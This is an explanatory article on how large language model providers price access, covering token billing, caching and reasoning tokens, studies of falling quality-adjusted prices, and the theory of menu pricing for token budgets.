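# Pricing and Competition Among Providers of Large Language Models

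## What buyers of language models pay for, and who sells it

A large language model is a program that writes text or code in reply to a request. Firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them, and many smaller firms sell access to models that anyone may download. Since 2023 economists and computer scientists have studied why prices have fallen so steeply, how a seller should design its plans, how rivals respond to each other, and whether payments from advertisers could determine what a model writes. Studies of language models that set prices for other goods are a different subject.

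Buyers get access to language models mainly through subscriptions or an API (application programming interface). Individuals mostly pay a monthly subscription for a chat product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, with a limit on use. Businesses that want a model inside their own software use an API, which lets that software send requests to the model, and pay by the token, a small unit of text. Sellers often offer the same model both ways. Subscribers to Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans can use its Fable 5.2 model, while API buyers pay $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million tokens received, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The vendor Yotta Labs (2026) reports that OpenAI includes GPT-6 Astra in several ChatGPT plans under a weekly or monthly cap on messages. Subscribers pay nothing extra for messages below the cap, while API buyers pay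 for every message. However, OpenAI also bills some Enterprise agreements for ChatGPT at token rates.

### Tokens and their prices

A token is often a word or a part of one. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and about 125,000 for a 500-kilobyte research paper. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the token as a factor of production, a medium of exchange and a unit of account. Tokens are an inconsistent unit of account because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Anthropic warns that the tokenization method it introduced with Opus 4.7 can produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text, so a buyer who switches to such a model at the same price per token may pay up to 35% more for the same document.

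Sellers quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. Input tokens make up the buyer's request, including any attached instructions and documents, and output tokens are those the model generates. Output costs more to serve because a model can process its whole input in a single pass but generates output one token at a time, with further computation for each. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), the main empirical study of this market, finds that the median output price is three times the input price and that the gap is wider for more capable models.

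Providers' costs probably don't fully explain the gap between input and output prices. In November 2026, the output price was exactly five times the input price for every Claude model on Anthropic's price list and for OpenAI's GPT-6 text models. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to have exactly the same cost ratio, which suggests that the price ratio is partly a convention.

Cached tokens are input that the seller has recently processed and stored in partly processed form. For example, software that answers questions about one long manual sends the manual with every question, and caching saves the seller from reprocessing it each time. Sellers charge somewhat more than the ordinary input price to store the text and far less to reuse it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage and twice the input price for an hour. For reuse, it charges one fortieth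 of the input price on Fable 5.2 and a tenth on most of its older models.

Reasoning tokens are those a model generates while working towards an answer. Demirer and colleagues describe them as the most expensive kind to serve, but OpenAI and Anthropic bill them at the same price as other output tokens. OpenAI does not show them to API buyers. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that buyers receive either a summary or nothing, and pay the same in both cases. Reasoning accounts for 312 of the 348 billed output tokens in Anthropic's sample usage record, and buyers have to trust the provider's count because they cannot see the tokens themselves.

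### A worked bill

The current rates for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list for developers, show how much the mix of tokens affects the cost of a request. Suppose a company's software keeps a 100,000-token manual in the cache, adds a 1,000-token question and receives a 500-token answer. In one case the model does almost no reasoning. In the other it generates 20,000 reasoning tokens before it answers.

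| Kind of token | Price per million | Short answer: tokens | Charge | Long reasoning: tokens | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.40 | 100,000 | $0.040 | 100,000 | $0.040 |
| New input | $8.00 | 1,000 | $0.008 | 1,000 | $0.008 |
| Reasoning | $40.00 | 0 | $0.000 | 20,000 | $0.800 |
| Visible answer | $40.00 | 500 | $0.020 | 500 | $0.020 |
| Total | | | $0.068 | | $0.868 |

Reasoning raises the bill almost thirteenfold, and the text the buyer can read accounts for about 2% of the new total. The assumed 20,000 reasoning tokens are within the usual range, which OpenAI puts at a few hundred to tens of thousands per request. OpenAI advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. Buyers can choose a level of reasoning effort and cap the total output. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the buyer pays for the input and the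 reasoning and may receive no answer.

Caching lowers the cost of the short request, which would be $0.828 without it. The company must first pay $1.00 to store the manual for thirty minutes at OpenAI's rate of $10 per million tokens, compared with $0.80 to send it once as ordinary input. It recovers the extra cost with the second question, if it asks within the thirty minutes. Buyers can easily lose the saving. On Anthropic's models, for instance, changing the general effort setting between two requests forces the buyer to store the text again.

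Token prices also vary with urgency. Anthropic charges half the usual price for batch work that can wait and double for a fast version of Fable 5.2. Both firms also charge $10 per thousand web searches that a model makes, separately from tokens. Two buyers of the same model can therefore pay quite different amounts per token, and the headline price of input tokens is a poor guide to either buyer's bill.

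### Developers, hosts and aggregators

Model developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, train models. Inference hosts run trained models on their own or rented computers and sell access to them. Together AI specialises in hosting, while the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer it among many other services. Aggregators are marketplaces that give buyers one interface to many models and hosts. On OpenRouter, the best known, buyers can name a preferred host or let software choose one based on price and speed. Demirer and colleagues report that OpenRouter adds a fee of 5.5% when buyers purchase credit, or 5% of the value of each call when they use their own account with a developer. The software firm Vercel runs a similar service, where buyers can route requests across several hosts and pay API rates, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* page.

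One company can hold more than one of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models and is their only host, and its cloud business also hosts Anthropic's models.

A closed model is available only from its developer or from hosts under contract with it, so the developer controls the terms of sale. In Demirer and colleagues' 2025 data, hosts of closed models charged almost exactly what the developers charged. Arrangements in late 2026 are more varied. Anthropic charges its standard rates for Claude on Microsoft Foundry, and Microsoft's marketplace passes on the bill. Amazon bills buyers who use Claude on Bedrock and has its own regional prices, and Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages. OpenAI leaves billing for its models on Bedrock and Azure to those services. Outsiders cannot read the contracts that determine how freely cloud firms can depart from the developer's price.

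Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot control what other firms charge for it. DeepSeek can sell access to its own models, but any firm with enough chips can host them and set its own price. At the end of 2025, Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open-weight models with at least ten hosts each, and hosts often charged widely different prices for the same model. Aggregators do not set model prices. OpenRouter, for example, uses the price each host sets and earns its money from a fee.

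### Some terms from economics

The marginal cost of a token is the cost of processing one more token, mainly chip time and electricity. The markup is the price minus that cost. Training a model is expensive, but the developer pays for it before selling any tokens, and selling more tokens doesn't add to it. Training is therefore not part of marginal cost, and a developer can have a large markup without a large profit. Buyers can see a developer's list price but can only guess at the markup.

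Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1%. Ignoring the minus sign, a price cut reduces buyers' total spending if elasticity is below one and increases it if elasticity is above one. For example, a 10% price cut raises use by roughly 5% if elasticity is 0.5, and by 20% or more if it is 2.

Products differ vertically when all buyers would choose the same one at equal prices, which is mainly how Anthropic's Fable 5.2 differs from its small, cheap Haiku 5.5. Products differ horizontally when buyers would still disagree at equal prices, as when one model suits programmers and another suits people who write marketing copy. Vertical differences explain why a cheap, weak model and an expensive, strong one can both sell, and horizontal differences let the providers of two equally strong models avoid a price war.

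### The two main data sets

Most of what economists know about purchases comes from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, and Demirer and colleagues use data from both. They assembled the OpenRouter data by scraping its website and recovering old copies from the Internet Archive. Prices start in July 2023, with gaps until November 2024 and daily data after that. Usage figures are complete and daily only from January 2025, and figures for each host begin in April 2025. The source's strength is its breadth, since by December 2025 it covered more than 650 models, with the prices that hosts themselves charged.

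OpenRouter's customers are not typical buyers. Most are app developers, many of them at young companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent tokens. They have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably change models more readily than a large firm with a long contract would. OpenRouter's software also does some of the switching, because it chooses the host when the buyer does not.

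OpenRouter published no history of cache prices, and the study's average prices leave out cache discounts. The error could be large for software that resends long prompts, since cached input costs a twentieth as much as ordinary input in the worked bill above. Developers also test unreleased models on OpenRouter under false names. The study counts one of these, Optimus Alpha, as a separate model, although it was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

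The Azure data come from inside Microsoft, where two of the study's four authors work. They record how many tokens of each kind each firm bought from each model on each day from July 2023 to June 2025, along with the firm's industry. Researchers can therefore see whether the same firm uses several models, which they cannot see from OpenRouter's totals. Azure also has more large, established companies among its customers than OpenRouter does. But OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure in that period, and a firm that also bought Claude from Amazon would look like a customer of OpenAI alone. The data end before the models and price cuts of 2026. The later journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, uses only OpenRouter data.

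Neither source covers consumer chat or the sales that developers make directly through their own APIs, so subscriptions are missing. The discounts that large buyers negotiate are also missing, because OpenRouter shows list prices. OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market. It handled a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft reported for Azure in the second quarter of that year alone. At that year's average list prices, around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, OpenRouter's volume would be worth between $100 million and $400 million. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' spending on API access had reached $8.4 billion by the middle of 2025. OpenRouter has grown quickly, from 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026 by the count of He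 and colleagues, but this growth also changes who its customers are. Demirer and colleagues warn against reading its market shares as shares of the world market, and they use the figures mainly to see how buyers choose among models and how quickly the leading models change.

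## How far prices have fallen and why

Estimates of how fast language model prices are falling range from about zero to more than 99% a year. The estimates differ mostly because researchers count different things as the price.

Four measures of price are common. The list price per token is the price a seller publishes, and researchers often follow it for one model at a time. The usage-weighted average price is total spending divided by total tokens, so popular models count for more. The lowest price at a fixed benchmark score is the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score on a standard test. It is the simplest quality-adjusted price, meaning the price of a fixed level of measured capability. The cost per solved task is the price per token times the number of tokens a model uses per attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

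### One market on four measures

A hypothetical market shows how far the measures can diverge. In the first year, buyers have only one model, Standard. In the second year, Standard is still sold at the same price, and rivals launch Premium, which solves more tasks, and Mini, which solves as many as Standard and costs much less per token. For simplicity, input and output tokens cost the same.

| | Standard | Premium | Mini |
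|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $12 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of tasks solved | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per attempt | $0.010 | $0.120 | $0.008 |
| Cost per solved task | $0.020 | $0.150 | $0.016 |
| Share of all tokens, year 2 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Standard's list price has not changed. The average price paid is also still $10, because 80% of tokens cost $12 and 20% cost $2. But the lowest price for a model that scores 50% has fallen by 80%, from $10 to $2.

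The cost per solved task depends on which model the buyer chooses. A buyer satisfied with Standard's quality can switch to Mini, but this lowers the cost only from 2 cents to 1.6 cents because Mini uses four times as many tokens. A buyer who moves to Premium pays 15 cents and can solve tasks that Standard could not.

### List prices and average prices

Developers of closed models rarely change a price after launch. Demirer and colleagues found that only 1.8% of closed-model listings on OpenRouter changed price in a typical week. A new version often launched at its predecessor's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An index that tracks each model separately therefore changes little. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built one from more than 21,000 list prices, most from archived web pages, and it fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The US Bureau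 of Labor Statistics also tracks individual products when it prices software for the consumer price index, so an official price index for AI could show a similarly small decline.

Launch prices have fallen fastest for the cheapest models. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and fitted an exponential curve to each. Economy models were priced below $0.50 per million input tokens, flagship models above $5, and mid-tier models in between. According to the fitted curves, prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, which are declines of 47% and 36% a year. Flagship prices halved every 3.59 years, a decline of 18% a year, but time explained only 3% of their variation, so there was almost no trend.

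Du's tiers make these figures hard to interpret. A model that drops below $5 leaves the flagship tier, so the flagship figures omit its price cut. Du also applies the cut-offs loosely. The definitions give GPT-4, at $30, as an example of a flagship, but the results use it as the starting point of the mid-tier decline. Du attributes the lack of a trend in flagship prices to the high price of reasoning models, which averaged 31.5 times the price of other models over four quarters. But the ratio was 83 in one of those quarters and 0.5 in another, so the average is a poor guide to any single quarter.

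The average input price that buyers on OpenRouter paid stayed near $1 per million tokens throughout 2025, but Demirer and colleagues found that the models buyers used got better. In January, the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks. By the end of the year, it came from a model that scored 0.44.

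Zhu also estimated a quality-adjusted index, which puts a number on that improvement. The first step was to combine 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability figure for each model. Zhu then used hedonic regression, a method that economists have long applied to computers, to fit this equation to the prices:

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

β is the price premium for a more capable model, and the month effects track how prices change for a model of constant capability. Each month, the month effect changes by the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while β times their gain in capability was 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted log price therefore fell by 0.51 a year, which means that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year.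 The 95% interval is wide, from 10% to 59%.

Rising capability at stable prices accounts for all of that fall, which came in steps. Half of it happened in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Moving the start or end of the calculation by a month can therefore change the rate considerably. The first version of Zhu's paper ran to August 2026 and put the fall at 0.73 a year in logs, but the extra drop came from a change of data source in the final month. The revised series stops in July, so it misses any price cuts developers made later in the year.

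### The cheapest way to reach a score

Researchers who look for the lowest price at a given score find much faster declines. Demirer and colleagues grouped the models on OpenRouter by Intelligence Index and tracked the lowest price in each group. For models about as good as GPT-4, that price fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. The calculation uses only the price of input tokens, so it leaves out any extra output that the cheaper models generate.

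Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole test runs, which takes the extra output into account. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices on offer at the time, for April 2024 to November 2025. Their benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, the mathematics test AIME and the software engineering test SWE-bench Verified. They kept only models on the price-performance frontier, which means that they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. Then they estimated:

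log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score is the log of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is larger than one from 50% to 55%. β₂ is the yearly change in log cost for a model with a given score. The cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year on GPQA Diamond and AIME. The average decline on SWE-bench Verified was similar but much less certain, because the data covered only 19 models.

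The most recent estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The longer report behind their article, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), dates the trend from 2023. In one example, a version of OpenAI's o3 from January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

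The table converts these estimates to a common annual rate.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Average input price paid | 2025 | about 0% | 1.0 |
| Zhu | List price of the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Du | List price, flagship tier | 2020 to 2026 | 18% | 1.2 |
| Du | List price, mid tier | 2020 to 2026 | 36% | 1.6 |
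| Zhu | List price at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Du | List price, economy tier | 2020 to 2026 | 47% | 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest test run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80% to 90% | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest test run at a given score | since 2023 | 92% | 13 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Lowest input price, GPT-4 class | two years between 2023 and 2025 | 97% | 32 |

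### Why the estimates still differ

Prices fall fastest for performance levels that models have only recently reached. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same pattern when they grouped models by GPQA Diamond score. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. An earlier study by Epoch AI found rates from ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. A single headline rate is an average over levels of different ages, so including more recent levels raises it.

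Estimates of the price decline also depend on their starting date. Token prices on OpenRouter dropped sharply between mid-2023 and early 2024, when few firms could match GPT-4. Demirer and colleagues' two-year comparison probably includes part of that drop, while Gundlach and colleagues begin after it and Zhu begins later still.

The largest remaining gap is between the cheapest model and the typical one. Over roughly the 18 months in which the cost of that GPQA Diamond score fell 725-fold, Zhu's quality-adjusted index only about halved. Zhu's regression includes every listing, even old and expensive models that a careful buyer would avoid. Gundlach and colleagues found that the yearly fall was almost half as large when they included all models instead of only those on the frontier. Buyers get the frontier rate only if they check the market often, test each new model and switch to it. A company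 that built its product on one model two years ago and never switched has seen a rate closer to Zhu's 7%.

Selection cannot explain all of the difference. In Zhu's data, the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability fell only 1.6-fold a year when that level was the January 2025 median, and 2.3-fold when it was the 75th percentile. These prices are per token, and the thresholds are lower than a record score. Roodman and Bye also count savings from models that need fewer tokens to reach the same score, and they let the buyer pick the cheapest reasoning setting.

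There is also some evidence that prices have fallen faster for typical buyers than for the average listed model. For 56 models with usage records on OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell about sevenfold a year when every model counted equally, and about 21-fold when models were weighted by tokens used. Buyers there moved quickly to models that offered good value. But the sample is small, both estimates have wide margins of error, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily.

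### Why a task can cost more when tokens cost less

A buyer's bill is the price per token times the number of tokens used. If the price halves but a model uses three times as many tokens on the same task, the task costs 50% more. This is common with models that generate reasoning tokens.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, measured the cost of running eight models on nine sets of test questions. They compared every pair of models on each set, and in 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. The combined input and output list price of Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 78% below that of GPT-5.2, but running it on all nine sets cost $643, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2.

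A question from the AIME set about the odds of winning a lottery shows how this happens. Both models answered it correctly. GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and 562 tokens of visible answer, which cost 1.4 cents at $14 per million tokens. Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 reasoning tokens and 586 visible ones, which cost 3.7 cents at $3 per million.

To check whether reasoning tokens caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill with those tokens free. The average number of reversed pairs per set of questions fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28. A revised version of the paper used 12 sets, some with models acting as agents, and the share of reversed pairs rose to 32%. One agent could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task, which also raised the bill.

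Buyers cannot easily predict these costs. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly sent the same question to the same model, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. A buyer can estimate the average cost by running a few hundred of its own requests, but the cost of any single request remains uncertain.

The study probably overstates the problem for ordinary buyers, because Chen and colleagues set each model to its full reasoning capability and buyers can usually choose a lower setting. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but Haiku seems to have run without extended reasoning. The study also compares the cost of attempting the questions, whether or not the answers were right, so it would not show that a model that costs twice as much but answers three times as many questions correctly is cheaper per correct answer.

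Chen and colleagues compared models at one point in time, while Gundlach and colleagues studied the trend. They estimated that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of any given score fell. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran a high-effort version of o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. A buyer who always wants the best model can therefore face rising bills, even though last year's quality now costs much less.

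It is still unclear whether the average solved task has become cheaper. Zhu tried to build a quality-adjusted index of cost per task, but every estimate was compatible with either a rise or a fall. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, used Artificial Analysis's cost figures to estimate that a given level of capability cost a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. The two results can both hold because CatalystNeuro followed the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu's index covers both cheap and expensive models. Zhu's data also included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier, so the failure to find a decline is not evidence against the 13-fold estimate.

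Test questions leave out much of what businesses pay for. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that businesses using models in production also need retries, automatic checks and often a person to approve the result. The cost of a person's time does not fall 13-fold a year, so the total cost of the work should fall more slowly than the cost of the tokens.

### How far to trust the benchmark scores

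All the quality-adjusted estimates rely on benchmark scores, and Demirer and colleagues warn that a rise from 20 to 21 on the Intelligence Index may represent a different gain in usefulness from a rise from 60 to 61. This matters most for estimates that use the distance between scores, such as Zhu's regression, which multiplies a gain in capability by a price premium. Gundlach and colleagues' regression also depends on distances, although they estimated separate trends within bands of similar scores as a check. The problem matters less for estimates that track the cheapest model above a threshold, because they depend only on which models reach it.

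Zhu tested how much the distances matter. Ten benchmarks link the older models in the data to the newer ones. Zhu could test nine of them, and six behaved differently for models from different release years, as they would if the questions had leaked into the training data of later models. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new, but it reduced the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices. With all ten benchmarks, Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error in capability gave falls of 40%, 53% and 59% a year. Without the six, they gave 29%, 30% and 32%, and for two of the three the margin of error included no fall.

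Leaked questions can also distort the threshold estimates. If a small, cheap model has seen the questions during training, it will reach the chosen score sooner than its real ability would allow, and the price of that score will appear to fall too fast. The problem is likely to be worse for old, popular benchmarks. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy and that readers should not treat their numbers as exact. Leaks alone can't easily explain a several-fold yearly fall in the price of a given score, since the fall shows up on tests as different as chess puzzles and graduate-level science. But the choice of benchmark could account for the difference between a fivefold and a 13-fold fall.

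### Chips, software and markups

Prices can fall because chips get cheaper, because models and serving software need less computing for each task, or because sellers accept lower markups. Buyers gain in all three cases, but markups can shrink only until price reaches marginal cost, while chips and software can keep improving.

Several techniques improve efficiency. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a small part of the network works on each token. Du gives the example of a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them at a time, which cuts the computing per token about 18-fold. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, so each calculation takes less computing. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one and can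 sell the small one for much less.

Most of the studies cannot separate these causes because they have data only on prices. If a seller halves its price, the data do not show whether its costs fell or it accepted a lower margin. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers charge a premium when they first reach a new level, and that competition and better technology then remove it, but their data do not show how much each contributes. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, added that investors have covered AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy that will not last.

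Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They assumed that competition keeps the price of open-weight models close to cost, because any firm can host them. Under that assumption, open-weight prices fall only because chips get better and models get more efficient, and any faster fall in closed-model prices comes from shrinking markups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price of a given score falls sixfold a year for closed models and fourfold for open-weight ones, and that chips become 1.33 times cheaper per operation. Shrinking markups then account for a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four), and more efficient models and software account for a factor of three (four divided by 1.33).

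Using the real data, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency cut prices by a factor of about three a year in 2024 and 2025, much more than either chips or markups did. They found that prices fell only slightly faster for closed models than for open-weight ones. But in a middle band of GPQA Diamond scores, closed models' prices dropped suddenly and open-weight prices did not. They attributed this difference to competition.

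This split depends on the assumption about open-weight models. Hosts' prices for the same model differ so widely that some hosts must be earning a markup or paying much higher costs than others. Gundlach and colleagues reduce this problem by using the lowest price available, but if the cheapest host is selling at a loss to win customers, its price overstates the gain in efficiency. There was also too little open-weight data for SWE-bench Verified, so the split relies on the other benchmarks. Efficiency here means everything except chips and markups, including better training data and distillation. Even so, of these studies, only this one used a method that could have shown markups to be the main cause, and it found that they were not.

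### Did competition take over in May 2024?

Du argues that technology drove the fall in prices until May 2024 and competition drove it afterwards. The evidence is a Chow test, which checks whether a trend line fits the data better with a break at a given date. Du ran the test at every possible date and chose the one with the strongest result, 1 May 2024, with an F-statistic of 5.74 and a p-value of 0.005. That month OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4, and DeepSeek launched a model at $0.14.

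The statistical evidence for the break is weaker than the p-value of 0.005 suggests, because that value assumes Du picked the date in advance. Searching for the best date makes a high F-statistic likely even when there is no break, so researchers use a stricter threshold for such tests, about 5.9 at the 5% level. Du's result falls just short of it. Du also used only 16 prices before the break and 44 after it, and chose them by hand as milestones. The launch of several small, cheap models in mid-2024 would lower the average price in such a list even if no seller had cut its markup.

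A break in the trend would show when prices changed but not why. Du's other calculations point towards technology as the cause. In one, 103.7% of the fall in cost comes from the part that measured inputs cannot explain, which Du interprets as better models and software, and −0.9% comes from chips. In another, the most quality buyers could get for a given price rose about fourfold during 2024, which Du also calls technological change. That measure then barely rose between late 2024 and late 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting new phase of faster, competition-driven price decline.

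Those calculations do not rule out competition either. The value-for-money measure is based on price, so a halved markup would look like a technological advance. The unexplained remainder could also include smaller markups. Du's best evidence for shrinking markups is a single launch, that of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's o1 cost $15, and Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power rather than the cost of reasoning. OpenAI probably had a large markup on o1, but the two models may also have cost very different amounts to run.

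Gundlach and colleagues offer a better test, because their data start in April 2024, almost exactly when Du's competitive phase begins, and run to November 2025. They attribute most of the decline in that period to more efficient models and software, and a smaller part to lower markups. Competition may still have mattered indirectly. DeepSeek's cheap models relied on an efficient design, and rivals who wanted to match its prices without losing money had to find similar savings. A direct measurement would need records of what developers and hosts pay to serve each token, and none of these researchers had them.

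## How a single seller would price a menu of plans

Outsiders cannot see what it costs to serve a token, but they can work out how a seller that knows its costs would price its plans to maximize profit. Buyers differ in ways the seller cannot observe. A student might be willing to pay a few dollars a month for a chat model, while a software company might be willing to pay thousands. If the seller charges everyone the same price, it loses the student or undercharges the company. The usual solution is screening, which means offering a menu of plans so that buyers' choices reveal how much they value the product.

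Economists developed the theory of screening decades before language models existed. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) traces the theory to Mussa and Rosen and to Maskin and Riley. The paper credits Oi with the two-part tariff, which combines a fixed fee with a price per unit, and Rochet and Stole with extending the theory to buyers who may or may not take part.

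Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2026), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, applied this theory to a single firm that sells token budgets, which are usage allowances that a buyer can spend on any task. They found that the most profitable menu consists of committed-spend contracts. The buyer pays for a budget in advance, and each token reduces it by only the token's marginal cost, so the seller earns its whole profit on the price of the budget.

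### Reducing many tasks to one number

A buyer usually has many tasks, some worth a lot and others very little. Call the value of task i w_i and the number of tokens the buyer spends on it x_i. More tokens improve the answer, because the buyer can supply more context or let the model reason for longer, but each extra token helps less than the one before. With a single kind of token, the simplest version is:

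value from task i = w_i × x_i^σ, with σ between 0 and 1

If σ is 0.5, a task needs four times as many tokens to yield twice the value.

A buyer with a budget of X tokens gets the most from it by moving tokens between tasks until the last token adds the same value on each one. Valuable tasks then get more tokens, in proportion to w_i raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). Substituting this division into the first formula gives:

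total value = θ × X^σ, where θ = (average of w_i^(1/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)

The buyer's long list of values now affects the payoff only through θ, and the plan's size affects it only through X^σ, which Bergemann and colleagues call aggregate quality, or Q. The buyer's payoff is θQ minus the plan's price.

Customers who use a model very differently can have the same index θ. Suppose σ is 0.5, so θ is the square root of the average squared value, and consider three hypothetical customers. A support desk values all its tasks at 0.5. A consultancy values a quarter of its tasks at 1 and the rest at 0. A law firm values half its tasks at 0.7 and half at 0.1. All three have a θ of 0.5. With an average of one unit of tokens per task, the support desk spreads its budget evenly, the consultancy puts four units on each task it values, and the law firm puts 49 times as many tokens on a valuable task as on a minor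 one. Each gets a total value of 0.5, and their total values would also be equal at any other budget. They would all choose the same plan from any menu of budgets, so the seller doesn't need to know what any of them uses the model for.

Slides from a later talk, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *The Economics of Large Language Models*, extend the result to several classes of token, such as input and output. They also cover fine-tuning, which is extra training on the buyer's own data that improves the model on every task. Q then depends on the total amount of each class, and C(Q) is the seller's lowest cost of delivering Q. Because of diminishing returns, each extra unit of quality costs more than the last.

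### Setting the menu

If the seller could see every buyer's θ, it would sell each one the efficient quality, at which one more unit costs the seller what it is worth to the buyer, and charge the full value. But it cannot see θ, and a buyer with a high θ can choose a plan meant for someone with a lower one. The seller therefore has to leave heavy users some gain, and more when the smaller plans are better.

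The virtual value measures this trade-off:

h(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of buyers with an index of θ or less, and f(θ) is the density of buyers at θ. When the seller adds one unit of quality to the plan for buyers at θ, they will pay θ more. But that plan also becomes more tempting to all the buyers above them, a share of 1 − F(θ), so the seller must charge those buyers less to keep them on their own plans. Dividing this loss by f(θ) gives the loss per buyer at θ, and h(θ) is the seller's gain after subtracting it.

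The seller raises quality until this gain equals the cost of one more unit, C′(Q):

h(θ) = C′(Q(θ))

It does not serve buyers whose virtual value is zero or negative. The rule works as stated if h(θ) rises with θ, which Bergemann and colleagues assume. The payment, or transfer, is:

t(θ) = θ Q(θ) − ∫₀^θ Q(s) ds

The first term is the plan's full value to the buyer. The integral is the gain the seller has to leave to the buyer, and it adds up the quality of all the smaller plans.

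### A worked menu

Suppose θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and C(Q) = Q²/2. The earlier example gives this cost function if a unit of tokens costs 0.5, because Q there is the square root of the number of tokens. Then F(θ) = θ and f(θ) = 1, so the virtual value is 2θ − 1. One more unit of quality costs Q, so the seller offers Q = 2θ − 1, and the transfer formula gives a payment of θ² − 0.25. The efficient quality would be Q = θ.

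| Buyer's θ | Efficient quality | Quality sold | Payment | Cost of the budget | Payment ÷ cost | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 5.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 1.75 | 0.16 |
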